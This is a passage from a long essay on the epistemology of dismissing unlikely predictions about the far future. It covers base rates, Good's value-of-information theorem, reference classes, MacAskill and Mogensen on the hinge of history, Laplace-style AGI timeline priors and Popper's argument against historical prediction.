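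It can also take a very long time to find out who is only repeating a rule. Alexander imagines an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers honestly study the lava and sometimes raise a false alarm, while others always tell her there will be no eruption. An adviser who always says this has about a 96% chance of being right for a whole forty-year career (0.999^40 ≈ 0.96), and even over 500 years the chance of no eruption is about 61%. In the story, successive queens promote the confident advisers and punish the worriers until no honest adviser is left, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

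### When several experts use the same rule

Alexander also worries that people who consult such advisers become too confident. They start out 99.9% sure that some upheaval won't happen, hear several experts agree, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were only applying the same rule that produced the 99.9%, their agreement is no reason to be more confident.

The difference can be large. Suppose three specialists call a claim false, and similar claims are true one time in 1,000. If each specialist examined the argument independently and as skilfully as the expert on crop disease, each would find a flaw in 95% of arguments for false claims and 20% of arguments for true ones. Their verdicts together would lower the chance that the claim is true to about one in 107,000. If all three instead dismiss every claim of this type, the chance remains one in 1,000, and asking a hundred more such specialists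 would not change it.

A listener often can't tell which of these has happened. If she thinks it equally likely that all three specialists examined the argument or that none did, she should lower the chance only to about one in 1,840. She would do better to ask them which step they think is wrong, since those who have examined the argument should be able to name one.

Yudkowsky described an experiment that shows how a group can reassure itself without anyone checking. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep under the door of a room. When people were alone, 75% of them reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. A person sitting with two accomplices who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. In an ambiguous situation, people look to see whether others are alarmed, while trying to appear calm themselves. People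 sometimes asked Yudkowsky why more people weren't doing something about the risk of human extinction if it was real, and they too were judging the danger by how others reacted. He thought the experiment might be part of the answer.

### Why free evidence is worth having

I. J. Good's theorem of 1967 gives a more general reason to examine the argument. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was addressing why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had left one in his unpublished notes.

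The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. Good proved that a reasoner who maximises expected utility never lowers it by looking at free evidence before choosing. In symbols, with E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible findings and a for the available actions,

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(a | Eₖ)

The left side is the value of looking first, then choosing the best action given what you find. The right side is the value of picking one action in advance and sticking to it. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes in *Don't Look Now*. If each American state adopts the tax system that gives its residents the highest income, total national income must be at least as high as under any single nationwide system.

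They also use a bet on a horse called Red Rum, which pays a dollar if the horse wins and costs a dollar if it loses. Suppose you think Red Rum has a 40% chance, so you don't bet. A tipster offers a free forecast. You think he is as likely to pick Red Rum as not, and that the horse's chance is 60% if he does and 20% if he doesn't. At 60% a bet gains 20 cents on average, and you expect to make that bet half the time, so listening is worth 10 cents. If his forecast could move the chance only to 45% or 35%, you wouldn't bet either way and listening would be worth nothing. It can't be worth less than nothing, because you can always act as you would have without it. Good's result is about what you should expect before hearing the forecast, which may still mislead you.

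A related theorem covers people who only want to know the truth. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the philosopher Graham Oddie with proving that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of such a person's beliefs. The theorem is useful for claims about the year 2200, since most people make no decisions that depend on them.

### When looking can make things worse

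A person who refuses to look at evidence therefore has to say which of Good's conditions fails. Most often, the evidence isn't free, because reading it takes time that may be worth more than the answer.

The second exception applies when people misread evidence. Suppose the tipster knows nothing, so that Red Rum's chance is 40% whatever he says, but you would believe him anyway. Half the time he would talk you into a bet that loses 20 cents on average, so listening would cost you an average of 10 cents. Alexander relies on this exception when he ignores arguments about ancient history, and so does Fantl when he advises against engaging with some clever arguments.

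Ahmed and Salow think that even a careful observer can be predictably misled. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point to any of sixty positions, numbered 1 to 60. A quick glance tells you the position to within one place. For 60 cents each, you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the number is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking, you give each a 50% chance of winning and buy neither. But if the hand points to 53, your glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. Wherever the hand points, a glance leads you to buy the losing bet. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which you can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is.

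The third exception concerns attitudes to risk. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argued that it can be rational to decide without looking further when the possible gains don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence. On her theory, a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain how this works with a lottery of 100 tickets. You hold one ticket and can choose between two prize schemes:

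| Scheme | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

One risk-avoidant way to value a scheme is to start from its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. The risky scheme is then worth

0 + 0.99² × $1,000 + 0.10² × $1,000 ≈ $990

so a person who values money this way takes the safe $1,000. Now someone offers to tell her, for nothing, whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky scheme gives her ten chances in eleven of $2,000, which she values at about $1,653, and she will switch to it. If it isn't, both schemes pay the same. Accepting the information therefore amounts to taking the risky scheme, which she values at $10 less than the safe one, so she declines it.

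Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if this attitude to risk is rational, it can also be reasonable for someone who cares only about accurate beliefs to avoid evidence. They leave open whether to accept that conclusion or reject the attitude. Either way, people who laugh at a prediction seldom make such a calculation. The exceptions can justify not looking at the evidence, but someone who doesn't look still doesn't know what she would have found.

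### A base rate is evidence about the case too

The last step of the four-step argument goes too far. A man who throws away a lottery ticket before the draw hasn't investigated that ticket, yet he is right to think it will lose, because the odds for tickets in general also apply to his. Yudkowsky himself contrasted confident expert opinion with this kind of calculation, remarking that ticket sellers would go broke if mathematicians couldn't calculate a ticket's chance of winning.

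Someone who screens a claim and gives it the base rate for claims of its kind has made an estimate, which may be a good one, but hasn't found out whether this claim differs from the others. With lottery tickets there is nothing to find out before the draw, but a prediction about the next century usually comes with reasons, and these can be much better for one prediction than for another.

People who dismiss claims also tend to give them probabilities well below any base rate they could defend. In one study that Yudkowsky reports, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. He warned that readers like to use such findings against their opponents and forget to apply them to themselves. The findings apply equally to people who make confident predictions and people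 who confidently dismiss them.

### Every examination stops somewhere

When he defended his mockery of Neom on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed out that even a careful examination leaves some assumption undefended. People have to question some assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned them all. If so, someone who calls a claim absurd at once and someone who does so after a month of work differ only in how much they examined.

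But that difference matters, because an engineer who priced Neom could have discovered that the Saudis could afford it, while a person who just laughed at the announcement could not have learned anything. Alexander agrees that some people stop too early, such as the man who hears about evolution and refuses to think further because he is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans. It is hard to tell on your own, before examining an argument, whether you are making the same mistake.

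As part of what he called a mediocre answer, Alexander suggested considering why the claim came up at all. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea immediately. Neom deserves more thought because a government has announced it, so a sceptic has to explain why anybody would spend $500 billion on something absurd. Alexander blamed a megalomaniac king surrounded by people afraid to disagree with him, but admitted that this was much like attacking an opponent's motives, which he hates. Yudkowsky advised finding the factual errors before discussing anyone's psychology. If Alexander is right about the king, the announcement is poor evidence that the project will work, but engineers still have to assess whether it could.

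He also suggested that everyone should occasionally investigate something they feel completely sure about. One person who does this won't learn much. If she checks 20 of the 1,000 startling claims at random, she has a 2% chance of checking the true one. If fifty people each check their own random 20, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them checks the true claim, and the others can learn about it from that person if they are willing to listen.

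### Judging the class or judging the case

Philosophers have had a similar debate about conspiracy theories. In 2010, Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two sides. Generalists think we can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones. Particularists, such as Dentith and Tsapos, think we should judge each theory on its merits. Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, objects that a general presumption against such theories "tells us what to think before we’ve thought about it".

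Most philosophers who work on conspiracy theories call themselves particularists, but Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, think their dispute with generalists is partly about what "conspiracy theory" means. If a conspiracy theory is any explanation that involves a secret plot, then the accepted account of the Watergate break-in is one, and no sensible person rejects them all. If only irrational theories about plots count, generalism is true by definition. Two people could therefore agree about every actual case and still take opposite sides. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, also call the dispute merely verbal as it stands, though they revive a version they consider substantial.

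People can fool themselves in the same way with a phrase like "doomsday prophecy". If they use it only for warnings they already consider foolish, they can always say that doomsday prophecies are foolish, but they can't use this to judge whether the next warning is foolish.

Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, avoids this by defining conspiracy theories as allegations of a plot that contradict what people with the relevant credentials say. Such theories can be true. People treated the allegation that the US National Security Agency was collecting data on Americans on a huge scale as a conspiracy theory before the public learned it was true. But most have turned out to be wrong, and Harris argues that this record justifies scepticism towards the whole class, as long as evidence for a particular theory can overcome it. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy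 Theories*, also takes a middle position and identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them.

Harris's view fits the rules of probability well, because the class's track record provides a prior and the details of the case can change it. Particularists can accept this. Boudry and Napolitano point out that both sides can agree each theory deserves investigation, as far as time and resources allow.

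Judging each case is harder when the claim is about the distant future. As Harris notes, if a conspiracy theory is true, at least the conspirators normally have evidence of it, which a journalist may be able to get. With a prediction about the distant future, an examiner can check the premises, the reasoning and any present evidence that bears on them, but she can't check the outcome.

### What someone who has only screened a claim may say

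A person can reject a claim on sight and still honestly describe what they did. The table covers cases where they have no law or proof that rules out every claim of the same kind, like the one the Academy nearly had for perpetual motion.

| May say | May not say |
|---|---|
| "I haven't looked into it." | "There is nothing in it." |
| "Few claims like this come true, so I doubt this one." | "I have considered this one and it is false." |
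| "Some part of the argument is probably wrong." | "The argument goes wrong at the third step." |
| "I'd give it about the same chance as others of its kind." | "It's a million to one", if the record can't support that figure. |
| "Three experts reject it, but I don't know whether they checked." | "Three experts have refuted it." |
| "I'm not going to spend my time on it." | "Nobody should spend time on it." |

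## Which base rate applies, and who bears the burden of proof?

Someone who judges a prediction's chances by how often similar predictions came true has to decide which predictions count as similar. Suppose a futurist says that within thirty years most families will talk to distant relatives through life-size holograms. Her prediction belongs to at least three classes whose track records somebody has checked. The last column shows the likelihood ratio the evidence for her prediction would need to bring a reader to fifty-fifty.

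| Class | Share that came true | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A famous futurist's predictions (Kurzweil's, as Luu marked them) | 7% | 13 |
| Innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely | about 45% | 1.2 |
| Those of Kahn and Wiener's innovations that involved computers or communication | about 80% | none needed |

A sceptic who says that such predictions usually fail has chosen the base rate in the top row, and an enthusiast could just as easily choose the one in the bottom row. Moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies the odds by about 53, a larger change than most arguments about holograms could produce.

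Philosophers call this the reference class problem. We can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability may change with the classification. The problem is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency within some class. But the philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the account that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. So the sceptic can't avoid the problem by saying that 7% is only her personal opinion.

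One remedy is to choose the narrowest class that fits, but a few conditions can rule out every past case. The hologram prediction is about communication, so the bottom row seems to fit it better than the middle one. It also concerns an expensive device, has a thirty-year deadline and comes from this particular futurist, and no past case meets all of those conditions. Kahneman's curriculum team had an easier problem, because their expert could remember other teams at the same stage of the same job.

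Choosing a base rate is also easier for someone who makes many predictions. An insurer with a million customers can check its probabilities separately for young drivers, city drivers and drivers of old cars, and correct them where they are wrong. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone who predicts many cases at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A claim about the year 2200 is usually a single case.

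Sometimes the reference classes differ only in how far back we look. Suppose somebody predicts that the world economy will grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2100. As Karnofsky notes, it has grown by a few per cent a year for the last 200 years, which makes the prediction look absurd. But over the whole of economic history growth has mostly sped up, and one model that extends this pattern reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The model's author warned that it fitted the industrial revolution poorly and that its projection was only a loose guide. Researchers also disagree about whether the past shows one long acceleration or several separate eras.

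### How wild is "too wild"?

Karnofsky says a claim seems "too wild" when some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. For example, college has stayed relevant for centuries, so it sounds wild to say that it will be obsolete in ten years.

He applied this to a much stronger claim of his own in 2021, when he gave a 15–30% chance that the twenty-first century would be the most important one in some sense. He thought AI might replace humans as the main force in world events, and might even found a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and lasts for billions of years.

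The simple way to set a base rate is to count centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries.

Karnofsky replied that this century isn't a random draw. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we are living near the beginning, when people are more likely to face a decision that shapes everything afterwards. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and people have already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. He therefore found it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that it begins within the next 100. Either estimate gives each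 century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it begins.

| Way of counting | Chance for this century | Ratio needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 centuries in all | 1 in 1,000 | about 180 |
| 100,000 centuries in all | 1 in 100,000 | about 18,000 |
| Tens of millions of centuries | below 1 in 10 million | over 1.7 million |
| Galaxy-wide civilisation begins within 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | about 180 |

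Karnofsky admitted that one in 1,000 was still about a hundred times lower than his own figures of 15–30%, though the actual ratio is 150 to 300. He thought other facts about the present narrowed the gap, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Specific evidence about AI had to close the rest of the gap.

Both sides therefore bear a burden of proof. Someone who says 15% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180, even starting from the most favorable base rate. Someone who insists on one in ten million has to explain why the century after the first computers is no more likely than a century picked at random from the next billion years.

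Karnofsky also distrusted objections that are too general, such as refusing to believe anyone who says their own cause is hugely important. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and he thought we should suspect any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. As a complaint about base rates, this goes too far, because even the eventual winner of a lottery is right to expect to lose before the draw. The complaint is fair against someone who sticks to the base rate despite clear evidence, like a winner who still expects to lose after checking the winning numbers.

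### Do we live at the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought the next few centuries would be the most dangerous and decisive that humanity ever faced, and that our descendants could spread through the galaxy if we survived them. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) argued that Parfit's hinge claim is probably false, at least on one precise reading.

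MacAskill calls a time influential if a person living then can expect to do a lot of good by spending a given amount of money or effort directly. On this definition, the hinge of history claim is that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He chose this definition because it affects what a philanthropist should do. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a patient donor should invest it for later generations unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

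His main argument begins with a base rate. Before looking at any evidence, he says, we should treat ourselves as random picks from everyone who will ever live. The chance that a random person in Scotland is among the country's hundred funniest is 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, the chance that we are among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion if a trillion trillion people are still to come, and one in 100 million if only a hundred trillion are.

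MacAskill knew that a tiny starting probability isn't enough to refute a claim. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it out, the order you see had about one chance in 10^68 of coming up, yet you are right to believe that you saw it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. He calls the claim that a shuffled pack came out this way "fishy", meaning that there is another fairly plausible explanation of why it appears to be true. For the claim that we live at the hinge of history, the other explanation is that we have reasoned badly.

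If the initial chance of being among the most influential people is one in 100 million, and people who really are among them would always notice, then having that impression raises the chance to 10% only if no more than about one in 11 million other people would have it too. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People find the events around them vivid, and those who want more done about extinction risk also have a motive to believe that the present is decisive.

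MacAskill then compared the evidence needed with other kinds of evidence. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about ten million. Under some reasonable assumptions, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 "decisive". The case for the hinge of history rests on informal arguments that few outside critics had tested. He didn't go through those arguments in detail, because he couldn't see how they could provide a ratio of ten million, however good they seemed.

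He also argued from past trends. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew of no way to protect humanity's long-term future, and considered slavery natural. We would rather he had passed his money on to us than spent it on what he thought was good. The same is true, less clearly, of donors in 1920 and 1970. If knowledge and moral understanding keep improving, people in 2200 will likewise wish we had passed our money on to them.

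MacAskill accepted that two facts count against his argument. Everyone still lives on one planet, so any person's resources are an unusually large share of the total. The economy is also growing at a rate that cannot last, which may bring humanity sooner to whichever inventions decide its fate. He thought these facts made it plausible that the most influential people would live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now.

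### What the random-person argument leaves out

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) replied that MacAskill had assessed a different claim from Parfit's. On MacAskill's reading, the claim can be true only if humanity survives for a very long time, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that our survival is especially uncertain now.

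Mogensen suggested claiming instead that the expected number of future people, the average over all possible futures, is astronomical. That changes the base rate, because if N is the number of people, the average of 1/N is not the same as 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose a population is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. Its average size is 505, and 1/505 is about 0.2%. But the chance that you are its most influential member is the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000, or about 5%. Most of that chance comes from the small population, even though it hardly affects the average size.

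If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, then the chance that we are among the million most influential people still to come is at least

0.1 × 1 million / 7.7 billion ≈ 1 in 77,000

This is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. Raising it to 10% would take a likelihood ratio of about 8,600, which is large but not out of reach. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumed 10% chance of extinction in this generation. Someone who puts that chance at one in 10,000 gets about one in 77 million, which is close to MacAskill's starting point. So we can't settle the question by counting people before we have examined how likely extinction is.

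Mogensen also turned the base rate against MacAskill's argument from trends, which requires that we be more influential than everyone who came before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance that a random one of them is among the million most influential is at most one in 100,000. If MacAskill can believe that we are more influential than past people despite odds that low, similar odds shouldn't rule out Parfit's claim.

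He also found MacAskill's key distinction unclear. Recruiting more altruists counts as investment, but changing a society's values through its religious institutions seems to count as direct spending. It is hard to see why the two should be classified differently, and whether influence has been rising depends on how such activities are classified. In the ordinary sense of influence, earlier people have an advantage because they can affect everything later people do.

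### Learning from a run of failures

Counting people or centuries ignores how long anyone has been trying to bring about the event in question. Laplace proposed a way to use this information. He asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed a constant but unknown chance each day and treated every value of that chance as equally likely at the start. If something has failed to happen in n trials, his rule gives

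chance in the next trial = 1 / (n + 2)

chance at least once in the next m trials = m / (n + m + 1)

Laplace's rule of succession works as if we had seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Researchers founded the field of artificial intelligence at a conference in 1956, and by 2021 they had worked for 65 years without building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. If each year counts as one failed trial, the rule gives a 1/67 chance of AGI in the following year and a 15/81 chance, or about 18.5%, within the following 15 years.

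The rule's early estimates are too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under the rule, those at the 1956 conference should have expected a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted in months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Nobody who knows how long ambitious research takes would accept these numbers, and the rule's estimates would remain too high for a long time.

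Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept Laplace's approach but let the user choose four things:

- the chance of success in the first trial
- how quickly failures should lower that chance
- when to start counting
- what counts as a trial

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N and we otherwise follow Laplace, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule sets N = 2, so 64 failures cut the chance from 1/2 to 1/66. With N = 300, they cut it only from 1/300 to 1/364. So a few decades without success should only slightly lower the estimate of someone who never expected it to come quickly.

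Davidson estimated the first-trial chance by placing AGI in several reference classes. Three of them follow, each with the chance it implies that AGI will be built between 2021 and 2036, if each calendar year from 1956 counts as one trial.

| Reference class | First-trial chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
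| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Famous unsolved problems in mathematics | about 1/170 | about 6% |

He had the best data for the mathematical problems, but considered them the least relevant class. The most relevant class, ambitious technologies, also gave the widest range. Forecasters often have to choose between a class with good records and a class that resembles the case.

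The starting date matters less than one might think. If attempts to automate work are counted from 5000 BC, and the first-trial chance is 1/100, the chance by 2036 drops from 8.9% to 0.22%. But this gives a year in ancient Egypt the same weight as a year in the age of computers. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the figure rose to between 4% and 5%.

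Davidson also tried counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years, which raised the estimates because both were growing fast. Overall, he put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible, and at 20% by 2100. These figures date from 2021 and deliberately ignore what AI systems could already do, so for anyone with more information they are a starting point rather than a forecast. But one of his findings still holds, which is that the 64 years of failure can't by themselves justify giving AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036. Someone who gives a figure that low must have believed, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, and she has to defend that belief.

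One reader of the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, which made the method "useless". No literal trial for AGI took place in 1957, but Davidson argued that his results come from the inputs and don't depend on taking the coin-tossing model literally. The inputs are guesses, though, so the method is better for showing which guess someone's conclusion depends on than for producing a reliable estimate.

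Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, used the Jeffreys prior, a relative of Laplace's rule, against MacAskill. It counts the imaginary successes and failures half as much, so the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 0.5/(n + 1). Suppose that each century is a trial and that the decisive one hasn't come yet. If we count 2,000 centuries of human existence, this century's chance is about one in 4,000. If we count only the 100 centuries of civilisation, it is about one in 200. Both are far above one in 100 million because the rule gives more weight to early trials.

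MacAskill answered that the result depends too heavily on the choice of reference class, as the gap between those two figures shows. He also objected that the rule would have placed the most influential people in the past, and that it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". He agreed that people who live early are more likely to be influential, but he wanted evidence about their situation, rather than the starting probability, to establish that.

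### Is every view of the long future strange?

Karnofsky (2021), in *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, argued that every view of humanity's future is strange. If he is right, a sceptic can't avoid the burden of proof by holding an ordinary one. He compared his own view with two others. On the "conservative" view, people will settle the galaxy but much later than he thinks, which still puts us at the very start of a history that lasts billions of years. On the "skeptical" view, they never will, which means that a species that has just learned to leave its planet will never get far, whatever it discovers.

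Economic growth leads to the same difficulty. MacAskill calculates that if the economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at modern rates can therefore last for only a tiny part of a long future, even though it sounds moderate to say that growth will continue as it is now. It sounds equally moderate to say that growth will soon stop, but that would mean the last few centuries were a brief burst unlike anything before or after, and that we happen to be living at the end of it.

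This does answer someone who rejects a claim merely because it would make our time unusual. All these views make our time unusual, so that can't be a reason to prefer one of them. We also don't need to be persuaded that the recent burst of growth happened, because we have observed it.

The fact that every view of the distant future is strange doesn't show that the views are equally probable, or that this century is the decisive one. Suppose a sceptic gives a 50% chance that people never settle the galaxy, a 40% chance that they begin during the next 1,000 centuries, with each century equally likely, and 10% to everything else. She accepts that all of these futures are strange, but she gives only one chance in 2,500 that settlement begins this century. An advocate who says 15% still needs to give her a reason for singling this century out.

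Because the alternatives are strange too, the burden of proof falls on anyone who is nearly certain of one version of the distant future, including one in which nothing much happens. The sceptic in the example has less to justify because she has divided her confidence among several futures.

### What a list of false alarms can show

Many people support their doubts with a story about an earlier panic. Scott Alexander wrote about one such argument, which he called the "coffeepocalypse". According to this argument, kings and other prominent people once warned that coffee would do terrible harm, and it didn't, so people who now warn about AI must be wrong too. Alexander replied that other warnings have come true, and that the story gives no reason to think AI is more like coffee than like the dangers that proved real.

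He tried to work out what the argument could mean. It might show only that worried people can be mistaken, which nobody denies. Or it might be meant to suggest that most technologies don't go wrong, but that is a claim about a base rate, which one example doesn't establish.

A longer list of past warnings doesn't help much if the person who made it went looking for failures. Lists of famous dismissals that turned out to be wrong have the same problem. If people have issued 200 serious warnings and half came true, a critic can still list a hundred that failed. Even if a complete list held ten warnings and all ten had failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1/12 chance of coming true.

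The compiler also has to choose a reference class. Some of the people who warned against coffee were kings who disliked what their subjects said in coffeehouses, and others sold alcohol. We can learn something from their record about warnings from people with an ulterior motive, but much less about warnings from scientists who have studied the thing they fear. Alexander's examples of prophecies that came true included the Second World War and AIDS, but hardly anyone predicted either one many decades ahead, so they are a poor match for a claim about the year 2200.

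Some alarms look false only because people acted on them. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread the year 2000, though people still argue about how much of that work was necessary. A warning that something will happen unless people stop it is not wrong if they do stop it, so a list of false alarms should leave such cases out.

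The hardest cases are when the same person has raised the alarm many times. In another essay, "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument", Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient not to take an untested dose of a new drug. The patient takes it and is fine. He tries larger and larger doses, ignoring a warning each time, and concludes that the doctor is always wrong, but eventually a dose kills him.

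Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose. Otherwise, one of ten increasing doses is the first fatal one, and each is equally likely to be it.

| Doses survived | Chance the drug is harmless | Chance the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 91% | 9.1% |

Suppose a doctor warns a patient before each of nine rising doses of a drug, and none of them does any harm. The patient is right to think the drug is probably harmless, but the doctor is also right that the next dose is more dangerous than any of the earlier ones. Laplace's rule lowers the estimated chance of harm after each harmless dose because it assumes that the trials are all alike, which they aren't when the dose keeps rising. Before we count a person's earlier warnings against the latest one, we need to know whether the cause of the predicted harm has been increasing.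 A preacher who keeps moving the date of the apocalypse usually can't point to any such increase, and then Laplace's rule is a fair way to judge him.

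## Is the distant future unknowable in principle?

Some sceptics don't rely on base rates, because they think nobody can predict the long-term course of human affairs, however good the records are. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that we cannot predict the future course of history.

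Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future. His main example was Marxism, which had attracted him when he was young. He had reasoned that if socialism was inevitable, everyone had a duty to help bring it about, and anyone who resisted shared the blame for the deaths along the way, but he later called this reasoning a trap.

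### Popper's argument

Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument, which has five statements:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of human history.
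4. So there can be no theory of history that supports predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second statement. Popper found that statement convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a physicist in 1957 had been able to write out a discovery expected in 1990, the discovery would already have been made in 1957.

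Popper accepted that this short version was not a proof. He published the proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), as Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains. There he argued that no scientist or calculating machine can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing.

Popper also limited his argument. He accepted that economists can predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and he ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. A forecast of how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in forty years is therefore fairly safe, since all of them have already been born, although a new medicine or weapon could make it wrong.

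### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch has developed Popper's argument further. When Joe Walker asked him in *Against Bayesianism* why the future of civilisation is unpredictable, he gave the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast how people would produce energy. That person would have left out nuclear power. Even if they had somehow known about it, they might have wrongly predicted that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere, because they could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

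Deutsch calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, one that is hard to change while still explaining the facts. He calls it a prophecy if it claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. A forecast of Mars's orbit is a prediction, even though people might learn to move Mars one day, because this would take extreme changes in the human condition.

Deutsch also rejects prophecies stated as probabilities. Zender quotes him as writing that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. Deutsch therefore rejected Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. But he accepted calculated odds that an asteroid will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because astronomers can explain how asteroids move.

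Deutsch applied the rule to himself. When Walker reminded him that one of his books seemed to promise an end to death from ageing within a few lifetimes, he answered that giving a date would be a prophecy. He said he could defend only the claim that nothing in known biology sets a fixed limit on human life.

Another of his examples is harder to fit with the rule. He praised a book from around 1970 that predicted that the Soviet Union would collapse by about 1984, because the author had explained why the system could not last. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Its fate surely depended partly on ideas that nobody had thought of in 1970, so a good explanation can sometimes support a forecast about human affairs despite such unknowns.

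### Laws, trends and longtermism

Masrani used Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future should strongly influence what we do now. He thinks longtermists confuse laws with trends. Laws of physics hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. But trends stop, so extrapolating from them can lead to false predictions. If a child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two, for example, it would be wrong to predict a height of fifty feet at fifty.

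Masrani said that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made the same mistake six times in a paper that set out six scenarios for the future. For each scenario, they multiplied the number of centuries by the number of lives per century, and the totals ran from 10^14 lives on Earth to 10^45 digital lives across the Milky Way. But a scenario is an estimate of how many people would live if certain things happened, not a forecast that a trend will continue, and the multiplication is correct if those things happen. The probability that they will happen still needs defending, and it was also the weak point in Thorstad's dispute with Yetter-Chappell over the 1%.

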